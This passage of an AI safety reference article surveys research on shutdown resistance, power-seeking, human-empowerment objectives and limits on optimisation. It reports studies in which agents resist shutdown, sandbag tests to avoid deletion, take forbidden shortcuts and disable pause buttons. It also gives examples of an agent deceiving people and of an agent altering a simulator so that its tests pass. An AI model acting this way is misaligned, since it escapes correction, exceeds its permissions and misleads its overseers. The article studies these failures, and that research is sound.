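*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) found much higher rates by giving agents decisions about themselves. In 142 scenarios, a simulated person asked an agent to take a step such as shutting itself down, giving up access to a system or reporting its own fault. Fifteen models acted to prevent, delay or reverse the consequences for themselves in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of these cases, the person did not get what they needed. Agents often agreed to the step but never took it.

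These rates are weak evidence about everyday use, because most of the scenarios combined several pressures, such as permanent deletion and no one checking. The definition of delay is also broad. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a delay rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person, which many people would consider reasonable. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had delegated the decision.

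They also tried to separate concern for the agent from concern for the task by changing one detail at a time. Agents deliberately failed a test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it had no such consequence. Unclear instructions or unfinished work do not easily explain this difference. But agents asked to uninstall themselves resisted in 10% of episodes, rising to 54% when their memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In that case, a user might well want the agent to object before doing something irreversible. Agents also resisted a cost cut more often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) than when it would remove the agent itself (51%).

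DReST would not necessarily help with every kind of shutdown resistance in Biyani and colleagues' two benchmarks. Thornley's theory is about agents that spend effort on influencing a shutdown button, but in most of the benchmark failures, the agent just issued its next command. An agent could stay on this way without any extra effort. For requests that the agent has to carry out itself, developers would still need to train it to comply, or be able to stop the program from outside. Cullen and colleagues plan to test DReST on agents working in Terminal-Bench.

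## Rewarding an agent for the power that people keep

An agent that doesn't care when it shuts down may still gain from resources, access and influence while it runs. Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for gaining such power. The opposite approach rewards it for the power of the people around it. Both respond to the worry that most objectives give an agent a reason to seek power, a claim that researchers have tried to prove mathematically.

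### Why most reward functions favour more options

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves the best-known version. A small decision tree shows how it works. The living-room robot can switch itself off permanently or go into the hall. From the hall it can go to the kitchen or the study, and it can stay in any of these three rooms indefinitely.

Suppose each of the four outcomes (off, hall, kitchen and study) has a different reward per step, and the robot values later rewards almost as much as present ones. It then heads for the outcome with the highest reward. Off has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 ways to assign the four rewards, and going into the hall is better in the other 18. If the robot gives little weight to rewards beyond the next step, it compares only off with the hall, and each is better in 12 of the 24 assignments.

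Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the general result. Suppose one action leads to a larger region of states and another leads to a smaller one, with no other way into either. Suppose also that, once we rename the states, the agent can do everything in the larger region that it could do in the smaller one. If we shuffle the values of any reward function among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger region as favour the smaller one, whatever the discount factor.

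Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer change. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of 0.5, the average of one such number. A robot in the hall with γ close to 1 has a power of about 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

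Krakovna and Kramar (2023) applied the idea to trained agents, in an argument that Thorstad also examines. Training covers only some states, so many reward functions fit the behaviour it produces. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them. They consider an agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or go to new states, including one it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the state the agent can return to produces another function that fits the training equally well. If the agent is patient enough, this second function favours staying on, so at most half of the reward functions can favour shutdown. If there were nine new states where the agent could stay for good, at most one in ten could.

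### Whether the count predicts behaviour

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake could steal it, kill it or use it to scare children, but the number of bad options hardly affects the chance that they will walk away, because they have learned what theft is from other cases. Current AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Thorstad accepts that models sometimes fail in new situations and that training might include too few shutdown requests, but the theorem doesn't support that claim about training data.

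A similar problem affects the earlier theorem. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with a network that the agent can never leave, made up of many harmless states such as counting sheep. In the example above, ten such states would bring the total to 13, and a sheep-counting state would have the highest reward in 10 of every 13 shufflings, or 77%. Either designers could make agents safe with this trick, or an agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case we can't infer much about what the agent will do from the number of states.

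This is a strong objection to using the count as a forecast, but it does not apply to a reward function that designers know. The living-room robot, for example, has a reason to stay switched on, regardless of what other reward functions it might have had.

Thorstad also argues that an agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet few would rob a bank for it, because they care about other things too. An agent that does seek power need not seek enough to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they did not prove it. As evidence that language models have competing values, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused, though what a model says in a chat is weak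 evidence of what it will do with real tools.

### Measuring what people can do

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an agent whose only objective is human power. The agent gets no reward for completing tasks and doesn't try to guess what people currently want. It has a model of the world, a list of goals that a person might have, and a model of how that person would act on each goal. A goal is a set of states the person might like to reach, such as all the states in which they are in the kitchen.

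Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the formulas from axioms, such as that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should count as an improvement. Let C(g) be the chance that a person attains goal g, reduced by a discount factor for every step it takes. With the settings from the experiment described below, the measures are:

one person's power: I = log₂ Σ C(g)², summed over goals

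everyone's power now: P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I), summed over people

the robot's long-term loss: E[Σ γᵗ · 2^(−1.1·Pₜ)], summed over time steps t

The robot tries to keep this loss low. Power is measured in bits, so a person who can be sure of attaining any one of four goals has 2 bits. Squaring C(g) favours reliable options. Two certain goals give 1 bit, but four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

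When a person's goals are all certain, 2^(−I) is 1 divided by the number of goals. People with few options therefore dominate the sum. Suppose Anna and Ben work in the same building and can each enter four rooms. The robot can make one permanent change to their access.

| What the robot does | Anna's rooms | Ben's rooms | Sum of 2^(−I) | P | How often it chooses this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens four more rooms to each | 8 | 8 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 57% |
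| Opens 60 more rooms to Ben | 4 | 64 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 41% |
| Changes nothing | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.3% |
| Opens 60 more to Ben, closes two to Anna | 2 | 64 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 1.1% |

In the last row, Anna and Ben have 7 bits between them, compared with 4 if the robot changes nothing, but P is lower because Anna has lost half her options.

The last column follows from what Heitzig and Potham call soft maximisation. The robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to that action's long-term loss raised to the power −5, so it usually picks good actions but not always the best one. They want this randomness in case the measure leaves out something important about power. In this example, it also makes the robot take rooms away from Anna about once in a hundred choices.

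The formula strongly discourages the robot from leaving anyone with only one option. If Anna and Ben have two options each, the sum is 1. If Anna drops to a single option, her term alone is 1, so nothing the robot gives Ben can make up for her loss. But this protection weakens as more people benefit. With three people who have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If one of them drops to a single option and the other two rise to eight, the sum falls to 1.25, and the robot counts this as an improvement. Designers can prevent this by multiplying I by a larger number in the formula for P. The multiplier would have to be about 10 to rule out such trades when up to 1,000 other people, who start with two options each, could gain.

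The exponent of 1.1 makes the robot slightly prefer that people's power stay steady over time. Ignoring discounting, two steps with sums of 0.5 each give a total penalty of 0.933, while two steps with sums of 0.25 and 0.75 give 0.946.

### The locked-door experiment

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in one gridworld, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and a goal square. Only the robot could fetch the key and open the door. The person's goal was hidden from the robot, so every open square counted as a possible goal. In the first of two training phases, the system learned how the person would move towards each possible goal. In the second, the robot learned its own policy from the power measure.

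In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the person's way. This shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions without rewarding any of the individual steps. But the experiment included only one person, so it did not test how the robot divides power among several people. The robot also never had to give up anything to help that person.

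### Behaviour derived from the formula

Heitzig and Potham worked out most of the robot's other behaviour on paper. Suppose the robot can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the robot commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, and labels them, a fully rational person can get either result and has 1 bit of power. If the buttons have no labels, the person has to guess and succeeds half the time, which gives log₂(2 × 0.25) = −1 bit. The robot therefore has a reason to commit to what each button does and to label the buttons.

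The robot also has a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose each of a person's answers is wrong 10% of the time, each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, and any mismatch between answers restarts the process. By the 2026 formula, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. The 2025 formula leaves out the time that the successful attempt takes, so a robot using it asks twice. A robot that values people's future power asks more often, because people can still change their minds until it acts.

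The robot avoids even small risks of irreversible harm to a person's abilities. In one of the 2025 examples, it can give someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it would remove nearly all the others. With 100 other options and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot hands over the pill only if the person's chance of taking it is below about one in a million per step.

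Heitzig and Potham also say that the robot will avoid overwhelming people with choices. In their formula, a person's power is highest with e^β − 1 options, where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. At β = 3 that is about 19 options, and the person would pick the one they want only 53% of the time. Many people would prefer a shorter list. With five options they would pick the one they want 83% of the time, but their power under the formula would be lower (1.8 bits, compared with 2.4).

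### False beliefs and disabled buttons

Some of the derived behaviour is less welcome. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether it is undesirable, because it occurs only when it raises total human power. In one example, two people can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each has a 75% chance of reaching their goal. If only one cooperates, that person has a 33% chance and the other is certain to succeed. If both defect, each has a 17% chance.

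Someone who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, which gives 33%, than by defecting, which gives 17%. If the robot convinces both people that the other will defect, both cooperate and reach 75%. With accurate beliefs, they could settle on one defecting and the other cooperating. The sum of 2^(−I) is then 1 + 9 = 10, compared with about 3.6 when both are deceived. The robot prefers the lower sum, so it gains by deceiving them. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts.

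The robot may also disable its pause button. Suppose a person can attain 100 goals while the robot is running and 90 while it is paused. A working pause button adds one more goal, pausing the robot. By the formula in Heitzig and Potham, the robot leaves the button working if it expects to spend less than about 9% of the time paused. If the person could attain only 50 goals while the robot is paused, the limit would fall to about 1%. The robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because the person would lose its help permanently.

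This is a serious weakness in an agent that people may need to correct. The more useful the robot believes it is, and the more often it expects people to pause it, the more reason it has to disable the button. A faulty robot that overestimates its usefulness could meet both conditions. Heitzig and Potham warn that a badly trained world model could lead to "wishful thinking" of this kind.

Fourie (2025) argues in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* that instrumental goals arise because a system needs certain conditions to achieve the ends its designers impose. He also argues that people should manage these goals instead of expecting to eliminate them. Heitzig and Potham's robot is an example, because it has a reason to stay switched on even though its only end is human power.

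An agent rewarded this way can also gain more power than the people it serves. In another example, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches. Most of the switches have labels that only the robot can read. It hands over the switches that people can use and keeps the rest, because handing those over would only delay opening the next box.

### Comparison with a penalty on the agent's own power

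A human-power objective discourages a robot from locking the kitchen and keeping the only key, because the family can no longer get in, but attainable utility preservation does not. If the robot instead copies the key and leaves the family the original, attainable utility preservation discourages this because the robot gains access, while the robot's score under the human-power objective does not change unless the copy affects what the family can do.

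An agent under a heavy penalty tends to do nothing, whereas a robot rewarded for human power has a reason to act whenever it sees a way to give people more options. A mistake in its model can therefore lead it to change things that people wanted left alone. The robot also needs a model of human behaviour, which the penalty does not require, and a rule for who counts as human. Neither design reliably prevents manipulation, and the human-power objective sometimes rewards deception.

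The measure of human power also depends on how designers divide the world into goals. In the gridworld, a large empty room counted for more than a small one with something valuable in it, because the large room had more squares. The problem in Thorstad's sheep-counting example also arises here, because a robot could raise a person's measured power by opening a maze of nearly identical rooms. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in more variations than others. They suggest treating every state as a possible goal, but the measure would still depend on how finely the model divides states.

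Heitzig and Potham also describe a more modest use of the measure, which they have not tested. A robot could work on ordinary tasks for its user but take only actions that it predicts will keep long-term human power at or above its present level. This would work more like a side-effect penalty, except that it would protect people's options instead of the agent's.

### Power-seeking in system administration

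Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often current models seek power in ordinary work without being told to. In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), seven models were tested on administering a Linux computer. Each run consisted of ten consecutive tasks, such as creating a user account that could only read log files. *SysAdmin* defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. Giving the new account read access would not count, but a model that also gave itself administrator rights it didn't need would be seeking power.

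A language model judged each task after reading the instructions, the commands and the tested model's stated reasoning. It flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of the flags. The reviewers also checked a sample of unflagged tasks and found no missed cases. When the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, the judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can at least detect obvious cases.

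During some tasks, Azarm and colleagues also sent the model a message telling it to stop, which included a security code mentioned in the model's original instructions. They scored refusals separately.

| Model | Power-seeking, corrected | Resistance to the stop order (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.00 |
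| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.00 |

The two columns rank the models very differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate came partly from confusion. It could see the names of later tasks and started on them unasked, guessing what they involved. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely sought power but rejected 60–70% of the stop orders, on the grounds that an attacker might have copied the code. Much of this may be caution about who gave the order, as in the shutdown tests with digital signatures. But the researchers' definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination, so the low rates in the first column depend on excluding these refusals.

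Warning the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests did not increase power-seeking overall. The judge flagged 1% of tasks with the warning alone and 2% with no added pressure. With the warning, however, Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to repair earlier failures and openly wrote that it was doing so to stay above the threshold. Task difficulty seemed to matter more. Models sought power in 8.7% of cases where they needed 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% where they needed five or fewer.

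### When a forbidden shortcut is useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether the usefulness of a shortcut affects how often models take it. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, an agent that had to keep a cloud service within its budget could request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. Other shortcuts involved disabling shutdown controls or using an account with more privileges. A program then checked the files and system settings to determine whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the result did not depend on a judge's interpretation of the agent's motives.

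The researchers ran each task in eight versions with ten models, three times each. That gave 210 runs per version.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Forbidden | 4 |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 |
| Rules unclear | 14 |
| Forbidden, task described as critical | 4 |
| Forbidden, critical and with existential stakes | 3 |
| Permitted | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
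| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), including 18 in which they had permission. The two versions that permitted the shortcut give the clearest evidence about motive. Their rules were the same, but models took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. This supports the idea that agents take such actions because they are useful. The low rates when a rule forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked also support Thorstad's point that an agent may leave a useful option unused.

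Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. Together they account for two thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, and no other model did so in more than 6.5% of runs. These figures come from only seven tasks, so they don't show how the models would compare in other kinds of work. Neither benchmark includes models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

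Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent long-term planning against users. In 83 of the 86 cases, the record showed an agent taking a shortcut to finish its task, and in 74 of those it had tried the official procedure first. When the procedure for the budget task was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

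In a follow-up, the two Gemini models repeated the three tasks with the most shortcuts, again with the official procedure blocked. They took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. That fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder of the policy, and to the same number when they instead gave the agents an approved way to report that they were stuck.

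## Limiting how hard an agent optimises

The designs so far change what earns an agent reward. Another approach is to assume the reward will be wrong somewhere and limit how hard the agent pursues it. MONA's short optimisation horizon is one such limit. Part of the case for a more general limit comes from theorems about what happens when a capable agent optimises a fixed, incomplete proxy.

### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

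*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features that people want more of. The features draw on shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and the proxy includes only some of the features.

Suppose the family in the living-room example cares about tidiness, x, and comfort, y, and the true value of the room is x + y. Neither x nor y can fall below 0, and limited time and space keep x² + y² at or below 100. The robot's proxy is x alone.

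| Tidiness (proxy) | Comfort | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the robot has time to spare, so the room gets tidier and loses nothing. After the second row, making the room tidier also makes it less comfortable, and the cushions start to disappear. True value peaks at about 14.1 and ends at 10, below its starting value.

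Comfort has to end at 0. If the robot stopped with some comfort left, it could remove a little more and use the freed resources to make the room slightly tidier, so it would not yet have maximised the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. They also model a recommender system whose four features are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two they put in the proxy, true value eventually falls below its starting level.

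The argument depends on two assumptions: the features compete for resources, and the agent can move those resources freely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore see it as support for impact penalties. If the robot had to leave comfort at 8, it would stop at a tidiness of 6, with a true value of 14.

### Whether the loss is inevitable

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Their condition is that, for any level of true value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a compact set. Roughly, this means no feature can rise or fall forever without the state becoming infeasible or worth less than that level. They prove that, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough, this condition holds if and only if optimising every incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level.

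Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted feature may not be able to fall far enough to leave the family worse off. If the room had started with a tidiness of 3 and a comfort of 5, worth 8 in total, the robot's final room would have been an improvement. It is too strong because it excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level. We could rescale the family's values to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which rooms they prefer. The condition would then fail, but the robot would still leave them with a room they like less than the one they had.

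Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. The condition holds for the room that starts at 11 but not for the one that starts at 8, because the best room with no comfort is worth 10. When it holds, the theorem that omitted features end at their minimum implies that full optimisation leaves people worse off than they are now. The condition comes close to assuming its conclusion, but designers can usefully ask whether they would accept the best possible world with none of the thing they left out.

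None of these results shows when true value starts to fall. Neth suggests optimising until things get worse, then stopping and building a better proxy. Designers would need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell if harm is delayed or has several causes. The agent would also have to let people stop it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy as the agent works, so that it always covers the features to which true value is currently most and least sensitive, while the other features stay fixed. Neth objects that this would require designers to measure every feature, and that they use proxies because they can't do so.

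In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can tell in advance when optimising a proxy further will start to lower true reward. They add that a perfect objective would not remove the problem, because finite data, limited models and incomplete training mean that a trained system never exactly satisfies its objective. But if nobody can locate that point in advance, it is hard to know whether a limit is low enough. Not every proxy reaches that point in practice, either. True reward did not fall for four of the nine proxies that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested.

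### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how detailed a proxy would have to be to avoid these problems. It considers an agent that knows its environment and maximises the expected reward from a consequentialist proxy, which scores outcomes and ignores how the agent reached them.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an average true reward below a threshold V†, which lies between two baselines. The higher baseline, V₀, is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline, V̄, is the best average true reward from maximising an uninformed reward function. A highly capable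 robot given a random reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function, probably with terrible results for people, so they take V̄ to be near 0 and far below V₀. The term "catastrophe" is broad, because if V† is set at V₀, an agent only slightly worse than the robot on the floor would count.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective rewards fewer power cuts and code that passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer could patch this failure after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

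To keep average true reward at or above V†, the proxy must satisfy

I ≥ (1/p) · D

D = V† log₂(V†/ε) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − ε))

Here, I is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward, and ε is V̄ plus half the accompanying standard deviation of the true reward. Each outcome has an average chance, across the environments an agent might face, of being achieved by an agent that aims for it, and p is the highest of these averages.

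The factor D reflects how rare good outcomes are. With V† = 0.5, D is about 9 bits if ε is one in a million and only about 19 bits if ε is one in a trillion.

The factor 1/p appears because the designer writes the proxy before knowing which outcomes will be possible. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely situations, each with its own set of reachable outcomes. The proxy has to pick out a good outcome in most of those sets, so the designer needs something like a list of a thousand backup plans. If p is one in a billion and D is 9 bits, the proxy must contain at least 9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes.

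Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. Describing one outcome (everything the agent will observe) might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the designer only needs to pick out a safe outcome, not describe it in full. By their own formula, that takes about 40 bits if one outcome in a trillion is safe.

### Testing the independence assumption

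The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Under this assumption, the value of a living room with a sock on the chair would be unrelated to the value of the same room with the sock on the floor. But real preferences have patterns. In the tidiness example, the short rule x + y ranks every possible room correctly, which no short rule could do if the values were independent.

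Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer a second theorem for one kind of generalisation. They sort outcomes into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same true reward and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this may not help much, because if the outcomes in a group tend to be either all reachable or all unreachable, reaching the group is no easier than reaching a single member, and p stays tiny.

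That step is open to doubt, because a broad group such as "the power stays on and the safety systems work" seems reachable in most situations by one route or another. If p were 0.5, the bound in the example would fall from 9 billion bits to 18. A bound that low would no longer show that a safe proxy is impractical, though it would not show that 18 bits are enough. The second theorem still rules out patterns that hold across groups, which people rely on whenever they apply a rule to a new case. Both theorems therefore describe conditions under which a safe fixed objective would be impractically long, but they do not establish that human preferences meet those conditions.

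### A moderate amount of pressure

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Instead of letting the agent maximise the proxy outright, they have it maximise

pressure × expected proxy reward − divergence from uninformed behaviour

No matter how few bits the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure gives a higher average true reward than V₀, as long as uninformed policies do not always turn out equally well.

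The tidying robot from the start of this reference shows the pattern, with its ordinary behaviour as the starting point instead of uninformed behaviour. It ordinarily puts things away 49% of the time, piles them on a chair 49% of the time and throws everything in the bin 2% of the time. The formula multiplies each behaviour's share by e^(pressure × proxy score), then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

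| Pressure | Puts things away | Uses the bin | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 2% | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 91% | 8% | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 31% | 69% | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 1% | 99% | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Moderate optimisation pressure mostly removes the chair option, which is common and has a low proxy score. Strong pressure favours the bin option, which is rare and scores slightly higher than putting things away. A designer who sees only the proxy score would see it rise with each row of the table.

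The theorem establishes that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but not how to find them or how large the gain will be. Marklund and colleagues also consider it an open problem to reduce the risk without giving up capability. They suggest that an agent could keep learning what people want while it works, which their theorems on fixed objectives do not cover.

### Quantilizers

One way to limit optimisation is to let an agent stop once it finds a plan that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues point out that this does not rule out extreme plans. A system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty might first consider making as many as physically possible, and it would accept that plan because it meets the target.

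A quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) credits to its researcher Jessica Taylor, starts with a distribution of actions that designers trust, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of them at random in proportion to its original probability. At q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q nears 0 it acts more like a maximiser that considers only actions in that distribution.

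For the tidying robot with q = 0.5, the best half consists of the 2% for using the bin and 48 percentage points for putting things away, so the robot uses the bin 4% of the time. True quality rises from 0.49 to 0.68. At q = 0.1, the robot uses the bin 20% of the time and true quality is 0.58. At q = 0.02, it always uses the bin.

The guarantee is simple. If D(a) is the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, then

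Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Suppose a dangerous plan has a probability of 0.001 under the trusted distribution, and q is 0.1. The best tenth has a total probability of 0.1, and the plan can account for at most 0.001 of that. The quantilizer therefore picks the plan at most 0.001/0.1 = 1% of the time, however high its proxy score. For the same reason, if harm cannot be negative, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. No strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected proxy score.

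### When a quantilizer is unsafe

A factor of ten is reassuring only if the trusted distribution is very safe. If 5% of its actions are disastrous and all of those score in the top tenth on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes a disastrous action half the time. Taylor and colleagues consider the main difficulty to be finding a distribution whose random actions are safe and whose best actions solve the task. If only one human plan in a million would cure some disease, a quantilizer would need a q of about one in a million to find such a plan reliably, and the bound would then allow expected harm to rise a millionfold.

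Repetition weakens the guarantee too. Over 100 independent choices, a plan with a probability of 0.001 occurs at least once 9.5% of the time under the trusted distribution, but up to 63% of the time under a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The guarantee can weaken even more when a plan has several steps. The trusted distribution would complete a harmful five-step plan once in 100,000 attempts if each step had a probability of 0.1, but a quantilizer that chose each step separately could complete it every time. Drawing a whole policy at once would limit this to at most one in 10,000, but the quantilizer would have to follow that policy throughout.

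*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on how the proxy is wrong. Quantilizers offer the best guarantee when the part of true value missing from the proxy can make an action much worse than its proxy score suggests, but not much better. If it can also make an action much better, a quantilizer can discard something essential. Suppose a person who tidies the house sometimes checks that the gas is off. Checking earns no tidiness points, so it might never appear in the top-scoring tenth of actions. If the missing part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

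Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies, training them to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, hopping, the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and an ordinary RL agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than ordinary RL on all three tasks. A quantilizer trained on the top 1% of demonstrations (q = 0.01) did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and playing pinball. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. A small q also leaves few demonstrations to learn from, since 1% of the 380 pinball games is about four.

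### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

Developers of language models already use a softer version of the same idea. When they train a chatbot on a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is normally the model as it was before this stage of training:

score = proxy reward − λ · distance from the reference policy

The usual measure of distance from the reference policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new policy's behaviour of log(new probability/reference probability). An alternative is the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, the average of (new probability/reference probability) − 1, which grows much faster when the new policy favours behaviour that was rare under the reference policy. Suppose the trained chatbot gives some nonsensical reply 10% of the time. If the reference policy gave that reply once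 in 10,000 replies, the reply adds 0.1 × ln 1,000 = 0.7 to the KL divergence and about 100 to the χ² divergence. If the reference policy gave it once in 10 million, the KL term only doubles, to 1.4, while the χ² term rises to 100,000.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain why such penalties can work. Earlier researchers had found that a proxy is completely safe to optimise only if it is a rescaled copy of the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues ask only that the two be correlated, with a coefficient r above 0, on the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. They say that reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives less true reward than the reference policy. They prove that

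true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The result applies only if the agent sticks to actions that the reference policy has some chance of taking.

For the tidying robot, r is about 0.9. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 has a proxy gain of 0.98 and a χ² divergence of 0.96. The formula guarantees that true quality rises by at least 0.12, and the actual rise is 0.18. If the robot always uses the bin, χ² is 49 and the formula allows a loss of up to 0.42, close to the actual loss of 0.39. The penalty has to be heavier when the correlation is weaker, but a designer can't calculate r exactly without knowing the true reward.

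Laidlaw and colleagues also distinguish between penalising how the agent acts in each situation and penalising which situations it ends up in. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes almost the same actions as the reference policy, but over time the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee anything about true reward. To compare situations, they train a second network to distinguish the agent's situations and actions from those of the reference policy, and penalise the agent when the network can easily tell them apart.

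They tested these penalties on the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations used by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, on a chatbot, and on a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight in each case. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
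| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions only | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ², actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ², situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
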